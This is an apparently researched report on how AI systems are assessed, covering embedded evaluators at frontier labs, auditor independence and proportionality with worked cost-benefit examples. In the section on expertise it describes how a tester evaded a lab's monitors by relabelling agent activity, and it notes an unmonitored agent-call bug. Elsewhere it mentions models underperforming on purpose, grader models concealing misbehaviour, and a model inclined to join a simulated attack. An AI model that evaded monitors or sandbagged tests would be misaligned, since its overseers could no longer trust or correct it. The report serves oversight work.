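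Surveys have a related weakness when they ask only whether an organisation has a policy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting responsible-AI policies, but that progress isn't keeping up with deployment. Questions about specific actions are more revealing. In the survey of product managers described earlier, far more had adopted some responsible-AI practice than had audited a generative AI tool. A better survey would ask who reviewed each of the organisation's last five launches, what they tested and what changed as a result. People could still exaggerate, but they would be less likely to confuse having a policy with following it.

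### How often reviews stop a launch

Microsoft and Google both describe their launch reviews, but neither says how many launches reviewers stopped or delayed. Microsoft gives a figure of nearly 2,500, which it describes in one place as cases that teams submitted, in another as reviews it conducted, and in a third as releases it assessed. Readers can't tell from this figure how many proposals failed or how many the teams withdrew.

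The number of launches a company's reviewers block would be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose one company stops 50 of 1,000 launches and another stops none. The second company's reviewers may approve everything, or its teams may drop their worst ideas before submitting them for review. It would help to know how many proposals changed substantially during review, how often managers overruled reviewers, and how many approved products later caused a serious incident.

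Internal auditors report directly to the board and check whether a company's controls work, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. At an AI company, they could examine release decisions, the rules for escalating concerns and the cases in which someone overrode a control. Outside evaluators already test particular models, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone independently checks these wider arrangements at leading AI developers. An audit of release decisions would need fewer AI specialists than an audit of a model, and its findings would stay current for longer.

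Internal auditors work for the company they examine, and the public may never see their findings. But even a small audit could help a board judge whether reviews change products. An auditor could pick 30 approved launches at random, compare each first proposal with the product that users received, and ask the reviewers what they had objected to. If nothing changed in any of the 30, the board should question whether the reviews serve a purpose.

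## What expertise each kind of assessment needs

Whether a review changes a product depends largely on who takes part. In the one-hour meeting about the medicines chatbot, the developer worried about invented facts and the pharmacist thought of methotrexate. They might not have known how many test questions it takes to rule out a rare failure, or what an attacker could do with a connection to the prescribing system.

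The table shows the people an assessment needs in four situations. The internal-use column covers a powerful model with access to its developer's code and computers, not a tool for summarising meetings.

| Who | Prototype | Pilot | Internal use of a powerful model | Widely used product | Likely error without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Leads | Explains changes | Explains what the model can reach | Explains changes | The others assess a version that no longer exists |
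| Domain specialist | For an hour | Designs tests and checks answers | Experts on cyberattacks, weapons and AI research | Checks samples regularly | A fluent wrong answer counts as right |
| Affected users | Seldom | Essential | Staff who work with the model | Essential, including people who never chose to use it | The team tests questions that nobody asks |
| Privacy and legal staff | Only for real data | Before the first user | For staff data and reports to regulators | Throughout | The organisation breaks a rule it didn't know about |
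| Security and insider-risk specialists | Only if it connects to other systems | Check access | Lead | Throughout | Nobody notices an excessive permission until an agent or employee abuses it |
| Safety engineer | Only if it connects to other systems | Checks how people and software hand over tasks | Essential | Essential | Every part passes its test, but the whole fails |
| Statistician | Not needed | Sets the size and length | Estimates how much the monitors miss | Throughout | The team takes a clean test as proof of safety |
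| Social scientist | Seldom | Observes what people do with the answers | Studies how staff supervise agents | Essential | The team mistakes users' approval for benefit |
| Independent assessor | Not needed | If health, rights or safety are at stake | Essential | Essential | The owner gives itself the benefit of the doubt |

### How the team grows

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends a similar mixture of people for British public bodies, including senior leaders, data teams, engineers, security staff, lawyers, subject specialists and end users. Ideally, a named AI governance officer leads them, and one person can hold several roles. The toolkit doesn't list safety engineers, social scientists or outside assessors. A council that uses AI to sort letters can probably manage without them, but a company needs them if its AI agents can rewrite the company's own code.

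For a harmless prototype, the builder and one person who knows the subject are usually enough. A pilot with 2,000 patients needs more people because the patients will act on the system's answers. A statistician can work out in advance which failures a pilot of that size is likely to reveal, and a social scientist can watch whether patients check a dose before they take it.

Assessing a frontier model requires experts from several fields, because someone who can judge an answer about viruses may not be able to tell whether a piece of code is an attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside specialists assessed GPT-5 for risks such as deception, planning of laboratory work and cyberattacks.

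Assessments of internal use need a statistician, though this is easy to overlook because there are so few users. If testers hide 20 harmful actions in an agent's work and the monitor catches all 20, it could still miss up to about 14 per cent of such actions, by the same reasoning as for clean tests of a chatbot. A security team without a statistician might report that the monitor catches everything.

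### What safety engineers look for

Safety engineers have methods for finding failures before they happen, and two of the best known suit AI systems. In one of them, failure mode and effects analysis, the team lists each part of the system, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. It then scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores.

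For the medicines chatbot, a wrong dose of methotrexate might score 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives 180. A slow answer might score 2, 8 and 1, which gives 16. The detection score helps because everyone notices a slow answer and few patients notice a wrong dose. But multiplying the scores has the same weakness as it does in simpler methods. A slightly misleading description of a tablet's colour, with scores of 3, 8 and 8, would get 192 and rank above the fatal dose.

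System-theoretic process analysis starts with control. The team diagrams who or what controls each action, then asks what would happen if the controller failed to act, acted when it shouldn't, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too soon. Suppose a chatbot correctly passes every question about methotrexate to a pharmacist, who answers each one accurately the next morning. A patient who asks at nine in the evening may take that night's tablet before the answer arrives. A list of failing parts would probably miss this problem because no part has failed.

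*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rismani and colleagues that found safety engineering frameworks could apply to AI risk management. That is a reason to try them, but it doesn't show whether a team with a safety engineer will find more of the failures that later occur.

### Whether expertise changes the findings

Advice to involve experts is far more common than evidence of what they add. In the experiments on Farsight, AI LEGO and Privy, researchers compared tools, not groups of people. The AI LEGO experiment had no developer-only teams, so it can't show what mixing roles contributed. Researchers did compare experts with non-experts in the Farsight interviews, but they interviewed only ten people.

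Kim and colleagues designed a fuller process for outside assessors. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, descriptions of good and bad practice, a report template, and interview questions for groups ranging from an organisation's leaders to communities that the system affects. The researchers tried the process on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed experienced practitioners.

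Two trials gave early evidence that the process is usable and can find problems specific to a system. However, its designers ran both trials, and two cases are too few to show how it would perform elsewhere. Most tools have less support. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how a METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so an agent could avoid them entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents' calls to other agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug in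 less than 24 hours.

These vulnerabilities were previously unknown, although Anthropic's engineers knew the infrastructure well. An outsider with only remote access to the model would have had little chance of finding them. The case suggests that an expert with inside access can find what others miss, but it's unclear how much of the result came from the tester's skill and how much from having three weeks to do nothing but attack the monitors.

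### Insiders and outsiders

Employees know which systems matter and whom to ask about them, but their promotion may depend on the manager whose launch the assessment would delay. Outside assessors have less to fear from that manager, but they see less of the system, and the developer usually decides how much they can see.

Outside assessors have worked with three broad levels of access. At the lowest level, they test a model remotely, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests would also miss weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

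At the next level, assessors read confidential documents and ask questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access lets outsiders check a company's reasoning, but they still depend on the company to describe its systems.

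At the highest level, called an embedded assessment, assessors work inside the company. The research groups METR and Redwood Research did this at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had planned two days on site but needed six. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the records and request more, but they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

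### The embedded assessments of late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team equipment and office space. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

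A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table combines their announcements with details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Size or length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with ongoing access | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
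| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), then its monitors | Independent reports, with possible redactions and delays |
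| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, with possible redactions and no results for internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team that studies models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

These agreements differ greatly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see the unedited reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about that one. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

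Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work in public. Apollo needs that right because it can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This limit on publishing protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but an employee who describes a hidden problem may have no document to prove it.

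In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to OpenAI employees, and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. The article also reports that Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

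In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained which evidence was missing, but a reader might mistake it for reassurance.

### What redaction costs

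Giving assessors deep access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

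That concern is reasonable, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research might increase the risk being assessed. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't weigh those interpretations. METR partly compensated by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Developers may also want time to act on a weakness before readers learn of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but when the problem is a misleading safety claim, a long delay mainly benefits the company.

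### How independent the assessors are

Money is the most obvious threat to independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies have provided access and the tokens to run their models. Goodfire's independence is more questionable. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Its findings may still help OpenAI fix faults, but readers should treat them differently from an outside assessment.

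An assessor that isn't paid by a company can still depend on it for the access its work requires. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He thinks the standards for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved.

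As Gyges points out, METR lacks a bank regulator's powers. Its assessments are still useful, since it found real flaws in Anthropic's monitors and published conclusions about them. The lack of powers is mainly a reason not to rely on a voluntary assessment as the only check. Social ties are also hard to avoid in such a small field, because the people who understand these models best have often worked or studied with those who build them.

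*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests three safeguards for assessors' independence, each with a drawback. Assessors can disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. They can wait before taking a job with a company they assessed. Certain senior American bank examiners have to wait a year, but a similar rule could put people off becoming assessors. Assessment organisations can rotate their staff so that nobody grows too close to the company, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. Where there are too few people to rotate, colleagues who work elsewhere can review the findings.

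### Seven questions to settle in advance

The same paper sets out seven questions for any embedded assessment: what assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect both sides, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. It recommends that assessors start with the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refuses a request should give its reasons.

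METR's ongoing presence at Anthropic comes closest to these recommendations on duration. The Apollo and Transluce pilots at OpenAI are fixed-term, which the paper describes as a weaker substitute because systems can change as soon as the assessors leave. A fixed end date also discourages assessors from pursuing an unexpected finding in the last week, though a short pilot is easier to agree on and staff.

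If assessors come only when the company invites them, it may invite them when it expects good results. Food inspectors and international nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced for this reason. An AI company would find unannounced visits harder to accommodate because it has to vet visitors and prepare secure equipment, but a resident team could make unannounced checks without those delays.

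The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with narrow rights of redaction. It says serious concerns should go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. Transluce has part of this arrangement, since it can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so it can press for changes even if the public can't.

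### Who does the work now

In ordinary companies, people hired for other jobs do much of the assessment work. Flores writes in *A multistage, interdisciplinary approach to AI assessments* that privacy professionals increasingly find themselves managing AI governance. He works in privacy himself and thinks privacy skills aren't enough, because an assessor also has to understand how engineers built a system, where its data go and how to secure it. Security and risk staff routinely ask such questions. His article is an opinion piece, so it isn't evidence of how many companies rely on privacy staff alone.

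Adding specialists can lead to conflicting advice. In Flores's example, the privacy team wants the data for an AI system kept in a separate table, while the security team would accept the original table with encryption. The manager who asked for the system may not realise that each team has answered a different question. Flores recommends a council that decides the order of reviews, sets deadlines and gives the manager a single list of changes. At the pharmacy chain, one person could do this job by reading both reports and calling a meeting if their recommendations conflict.

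People who can assess frontier models are scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that relatively few organisations are qualified, and that they may have to take staff away from pre-release tests. The same few organisations come up repeatedly. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public knows about both companies.

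Gomez and colleagues suggest reserving scarce AI specialists for the parts of an assessment that need them. Auditors with ordinary training in IT and security can check most access controls, logs and incident response plans, so a company could employ a chief auditor and hire outside specialists for the rest. Dividing the work too strictly is risky, though, because a routine check of the logs might have missed the flaw METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

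### Whether AI can replace missing experts

The case for AI tools is strongest when they are used as a source of suggestions. The Privy experiment showed that a language model's suggestions can improve a beginner's work. It doesn't show that AI can replace a specialist, because no privacy experts did the same task for comparison and experts had to judge the results.

AI can also read far more than people can. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents. If six assessors each read one transcript every five minutes, eight hours each working day, they would take more than 3,000 years, so software has to do most of this reading, while people check a sample.

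It is less clear how far to trust the software. METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of their analysis at OpenAI to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic's automated tests also failed to detect severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, although the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Models that grade other models can be fooled or biased, and might help them conceal misbehaviour.

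The pharmacy chain could test an AI reviewer before relying on it. A pharmacist could plant ten dangerous errors among 200 otherwise correct answers and count how many the reviewer finds. If it finds nine, its true detection rate for such errors could still be from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent, so the chain would need more examples. The test should also include errors the chatbot has actually made, because a reviewer based on the same language model may repeat the chatbot's mistake about a medicine and approve the wrong answer every time.

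### What a small organisation can borrow

A six-person firm can't hire nine kinds of specialist, but it can use many of the questions they would ask. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is free and includes lists of questions, a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard. One question is whether the organisation has the expertise to understand its legal position. A firm that answers no knows it needs a legal adviser. The interview questions and report template from Kim and colleagues are also online, but they are intended for experienced assessors.

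A new firm can make up for some of its inexperience by reading public incident databases. Before launching an assistant that books dental appointments, it could spend an hour reading about booking systems and chatbots that failed, then ask a receptionist at a client's clinic which of those failures could happen there. The receptionist will probably know what happens when two patients arrive for the same appointment, and is a domain specialist as well as an affected user.

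Two small firms could get an outside opinion by reviewing each other's riskiest launches, provided they don't compete and can protect each other's confidential information. Neither would have the standing of a professional assessor, but they could still state, as Transluce does, who paid, what the reviewer saw and which requests the system's owner refused. This would take about half a page.

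## The argument for proportionate assessment

Two small firms that review each other's riskiest launches spend a few hours on the work, while a frontier developer may host six assessors for months. The usual justification for such differences is proportionality, the principle that the burden of an assessment should match the risk and the information gained. For a system's stage and reach, the argument runs as follows:

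1. Assessment is costly.
2. An assessment is worth more when it could prevent more harm.
3. A system's stage and reach indicate in advance how much harm it could do.
4. Organisations can sort systems by stage and reach cheaply and honestly.
5. Therefore, small and early systems should get lighter assessments.

Few people would deny that assessments take resources, or that preventing a large harm is worth more than preventing a small one. The claims about stage of development, reach and honest sorting are much less certain.

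### What assessments cost

Some of the best evidence on the cost of such duties comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of its effects. One found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 per cent. Another found that firms stored 26 per cent less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent because data is a small part of those costs. The GDPR requires much more than assessments, so assessments alone presumably cost less. A critic could therefore argue that the burden is too small to justify a light review of any AI system.

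But the averages hide large differences. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites research in which a 200 per cent rise in compliance costs could cut a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to −7 per cent. If nothing else changed, that start-up was already spending a tenth of its revenue on compliance, which is an unusually heavy burden.

A better reply to the critic is that assessors' time is scarce even where money isn't, so assessing a harmless demonstration can leave them less time for a product that patients use.

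### When an assessment is worth its cost

The link between value and harm can be stated exactly. Let q be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, d the chance that an assessment finds it, L the loss if the flaw goes unnoticed, F the cost of fixing it, and C the cost of the assessment.

If the developer goes ahead without an assessment, its expected loss is q × L. If it assesses the system, it pays C. Should there be a flaw, it then either finds and fixes it, at a cost of F, or misses it and suffers L. The expected total is:

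C + q × [d × F + (1 − d) × L]

The assessment is worthwhile if this total is smaller than q × L, which simplifies to:

q × d × (L − F) > C

L has to include harm to everyone, not just the developer. A pharmacy chain that counts only its own lawsuits will assess too little. Similarly, d has to include the chance that someone acts on the finding, because a flaw that reviewers report but managers ignore still causes the full loss. The formula leaves out false alarms, which add the cost of fixing things that weren't broken.

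All the numbers in these three cases are invented.

| Case | q | d | L | F | Value of assessment | C | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prototype: five colleagues ask the medicines chatbot invented questions | 50% | 90% | $2,000 | $500 | $675 | $6,750 | No |
| Mass product: the public asks the chatbot 10 million questions a day | 5% | 50% | $200 million | $1 million | About $5 million | $1 million | Yes |
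| Prototype agent: one week old, with one user and internet access | 2% | 30% | $20 million | $20,000 | About $120,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

The harmless prototype is by far the most likely to have a flaw, but the worst result is a few days of wasted work. An assessment that takes three people a week costs $6,750 and would save only $1,500, even if the prototype were certain to have a flaw and the assessment certain to find it. A one-hour meeting that costs $180 and catches half of such flaws would be worth $375. The formula therefore supports a light assessment of the prototype rather than none.

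The agent is at as early a stage as the harmless prototype and has fewer users, but assessing it is worth far more because it could break into another company's systems, as agents did during tests in 2026. If the developer cuts the internet connection and the possible loss falls to $2,000, with a fix costing $500, the same assessment is worth $9, even though the agent is still at the same stage. This is why isolation is often better value than assessment, provided that it works.

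The formula also helps decide how thorough an assessment should be. For the mass product, extra work that raises d from 50 to 60 per cent is worth about $1 million, so the chain should do it if it costs less. Returns usually diminish. If 100,000 test questions already have a 63 per cent chance of revealing a rare failure, even 100 times as many can add at most 37 percentage points. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* points out that testers who repeat each prompt many times can set the cost in advance, and trade it against precision, by choosing the number of repetitions.

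### When nobody knows the numbers

Developers usually have to guess q, d and L, which makes the formula's result mostly a guess too, but they can often work backwards. With the other figures unchanged, the agent's assessment breaks even at a 1-in-120 chance of a serious flaw. The developer only has to judge whether the chance is plausibly higher than that, and can do so without knowing whether it is 2 per cent or 10 per cent.

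In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis for regulators who know the range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it. The method fails when the possible outcomes range from no harm to catastrophe, because the answer depends entirely on the unknown probabilities.

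The value of d is especially easy to overestimate because an assessment is more likely to find some kinds of flaw than others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety evaluations are informative, and that the useful question is which propositions they establish. A test of whether the medicines chatbot refuses to help poisoners may be excellent at finding failures to refuse but have no chance of finding a wrong dose of methotrexate.

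If d is close to zero, an assessment isn't worthwhile under the formula, however large the possible loss. But the formula only compares an assessment with proceeding unassessed, and the developer can also restrict the system or abandon it. Those are likely to be the better options when the stakes are high and tests can't distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one.

### Whether stage and reach predict harm

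Some early systems can do significant harm even with few users, including the prototype agent and any unreleased frontier model with access to its developer's code. Defenders of proportionality can reply that a small trial limits the damage if somebody enforces its restrictions.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, makes this reply precise. A regulator can mistakenly stop a good technology or allow a harmful one. If the expected loss from one mistake is much larger than from the other, the regulator should decide at once. Otherwise, it should wait and monitor. A regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of limited size and length, limits the harm from wrongly allowing a technology, so the regulator can wait and learn.

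The medicines chatbot fits this well, because a pilot with 2,000 patients limits how many people it could poison. Kaivanto thinks general-purpose models don't fit. Their uses are so open-ended that nobody can list the possible losses, and people can copy some of them across borders. Restricting a trial to 20 users doesn't necessarily limit its consequences.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their mathematical model, a developer learns about a technology's dangers as it works, while the regulator doesn't know what the developer is learning or how quickly. The developer also wants to take the work further than the regulator would. In this model, the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer might learn, is a fixed fee to take part, no further charge as the work proceeds, and a hard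 limit at which the work has to stop.

Below the limit, the developer pays no extra charges that would distort its response to bad news, so it stops if it becomes pessimistic enough. The limit protects against the optimism that develops when no disasters occur. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent is dangerous, and a dangerous agent causes a disaster in 1 per cent of weeks. After 20 quiet weeks, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen only to 45 per cent. The developer may find this encouraging enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. Without a hard limit, the regulator's losses in the model can grow without bound.

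The limit can move only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so it helps if the regulator has expertise. The result is a theorem about a simplified world in which the regulator can observe how far development has gone and enforce the limit, but it suggests a better version of the claim about stage. "Early" and "small" are good reasons for a light assessment only when they describe more than the project's current state and refer to limits the developer can't quietly exceed, such as access for only five named accounts and the absence of a connection.

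### Whether organisations can sort systems honestly

Whoever labels a system usually gains from giving it a lower-risk label. When US agencies reclassified AI uses, it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the agencies were correcting a mistake or evading scrutiny. Outside supervision doesn't fully solve this problem. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on a long line of economic research showing how industries capture their regulators, and auditors can be captured too.

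Sorting proposals by risk can be worthwhile even with some honest errors. Suppose an organisation has 100 proposals and a full assessment of each would cost $6,750, or $675,000 in total. If it instead spends $180 on a quick look at each and fully assesses only the 14 that seem risky, it spends $112,500 and saves $562,500. If the quick look misses one system like the prototype agent, whose assessment was worth $120,000, the organisation still saves money overall. If it misses one like the public chatbot, whose assessment was worth $5 million, the organisation loses far more than it saved.

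Dishonest errors are worse because a team has most reason to disguise the system that would face the longest review, which is often the most dangerous one. Fully assessing a random sample of the exempted systems would help. If a team saves $6,750 by mislabelling a system and has a 1-in-10 chance of being caught, the penalty would need to exceed $67,500 to deter it on financial grounds alone. The penalty might have to be larger still, because avoiding a month's delay may be worth far more to the team than $6,750.

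It also helps to sort systems by facts that are hard to dispute, such as the amount of training computation, which Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes as the AI Act's proxy for capability. For a prototype, whether it can send anything over the internet is easy to check and closely related to the possible loss.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced

In the EU, proportionality is also a binding legal principle that limits what regulators can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply it to the evaluations that developers of the most advanced models must carry out. Their *Science* article came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of them work, though they write in a personal capacity. They divide the proportionality test into three parts.

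An evaluation is suitable if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, relate to the specific risk and follow sound measurement practice. A multiple-choice exam that every new model passes is unsuitable because it can no longer detect changes in performance.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusiveness, such as a demand for access to sensitive parts of a model.

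An assessment is proportionate if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information it provides. Whether it meets that standard depends on how risky the model seems and how confident anyone can be in that estimate. When there is no estimate yet, a regulator can start from early signs such as the training data and the number of potential users. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the developer's size and capacity.

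The three parts fit on a chart with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each point is a particular evaluation, and each evaluation method forms a curve because the same method can use more samples or give the model better tools. Points below the minimum level of effectiveness aren't suitable. Of the rest, a point is necessary only if no other evaluation is as effective with less burden. The necessary points form the outer edge, which economists call the Pareto frontier, and the regulator picks a balanced point on it.

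Suppose the pharmacy chain can choose between three tests for dosing errors. One costs $10,000 and finds 60 per cent of serious flaws, another costs $20,000 and finds 50 per cent, and a third costs $40,000 and finds 80 per cent. The $20,000 test isn't necessary, because the cheapest test finds more. The other two are on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on whether finding another 20 per cent of serious flaws is worth an extra $30,000. By the earlier formula, it is if q × 0.2 × (L − F) exceeds $30,000.

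Mougan and colleagues would probably find that calculation too simple. They argue that no single metric can measure how informative an evaluation is, because one evaluation may be more realistic and another more statistically precise. They leave the choice to "a scientifically grounded normative judgment" and call for research on how to make it. This accurately reflects the limits of the science, but it leaves a developer and a regulator plenty of room to disagree.

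### Cheap tests first

In the worked example, a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in publicly available code. Three existing methods test for this ability, but none covers every kind of cyberattack.

| Method | What the model faces | What the result is worth | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code segments with planted flaws, which the test points out to it | Failure is informative; success is only a weak sign of risk | Low: self-contained and cheap to run |
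| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to those of human experts | Shows at which steps the model fails | Higher: several systems to set up and more computation |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, to find and exploit from start to finish | The most realistic and statistically reliable | Apparently the highest |

Each method can provide something that the others can't match at a lower burden, so all three are on the frontier. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval by default and move on to the others if the model does well or there are other signs of risk. A model that can't exploit a flaw after being shown the faulty lines is unlikely to find one on its own. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. Mougan and colleagues also present this approach as a way to reconcile proportionality with precaution.

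The savings depend on how many models the cheap test can clear. If the cheap test costs $2,000 and the expensive one $100,000, screening 100 models and fully testing 30 costs $3.2 million, compared with $10 million for fully testing them all. Screening saves money if it rightly clears more than 2 per cent of models. But it would clear almost none of the newest frontier models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can find unknown flaws by itself, so there is no need to test whether it can exploit a flaw that someone points out to it. Evaluators should start such models on the more demanding test.

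A failed test is also informative only if the model used its full ability and had the right tools. A model might underperform on purpose, or fail a simple test but succeed with better software. Mougan and colleagues require the failure to be convincing and unambiguous, which helps, but a simple test may not be able to show that.

### Two systems with opposite problems

Two more invented systems help test proportionality against rival approaches. A six-person firm sells a dose calculator to clinics that treat a rare disease. A hidden flaw gives each of the clinics' 200 patients a 1-in-100 chance per year of dying from a wrong dose. A large company runs a shopping assistant with 10 million users, and a flaw in its recommendations costs each user $2 a year.

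If an analyst values each death at $5 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year from the calculator and $20 million from the shopping assistant. Both figures easily justify an assessment, but if there is only one team of assessors, a rule based on total loss would assign it to the shopping assistant. If the analyst values a death at more than $10 million, the calculator would come first, so the decision depends on a number that the analyst has to choose. A rule that required assessment only for systems with at least one million users would miss the calculator.

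### Precaution under deep uncertainty

Supporters of precaution think a lack of evidence about a grave danger is a reason to act rather than wait. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely this is. They also think developers should have to show that their products are safe before selling them, because developers have the most information. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support.

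How demanding the precautionary principle is depends on the standard of proof. Kaivanto distinguishes a weak version, in which uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures, from a stricter one that forbids an activity until science shows that it will do no harm. No developer could meet the stricter standard, since even 30 million tests without a failure leave some risk. The weak version is compatible with proportionality because it still requires comparing costs.

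Under a related rule, called maximin, people choose the option with the least bad worst case. Its critics say it would justify spending almost anything to avoid a remote danger. Sunstein accepts part of this criticism. A society that spent heavily on preventing every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to prevent a very bad outcome with a 90 per cent chance. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up a great deal.

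That describes the prototype agent quite well, since its worst case is a break-in at another company and disconnecting it for a week does little harm. It describes a decision to halt all frontier AI much less well, because the technology's possible benefits are also enormous.

A precautionary approach would give the dose calculator priority over the shopping assistant, because death is irreversible and the firm doesn't yet know how often the calculator is wrong. Precaution matters little for the assistant if everyone is sure that the worst outcome is a loss of $2. It becomes relevant again if the assistant might also be gradually changing what 10 million people believe.

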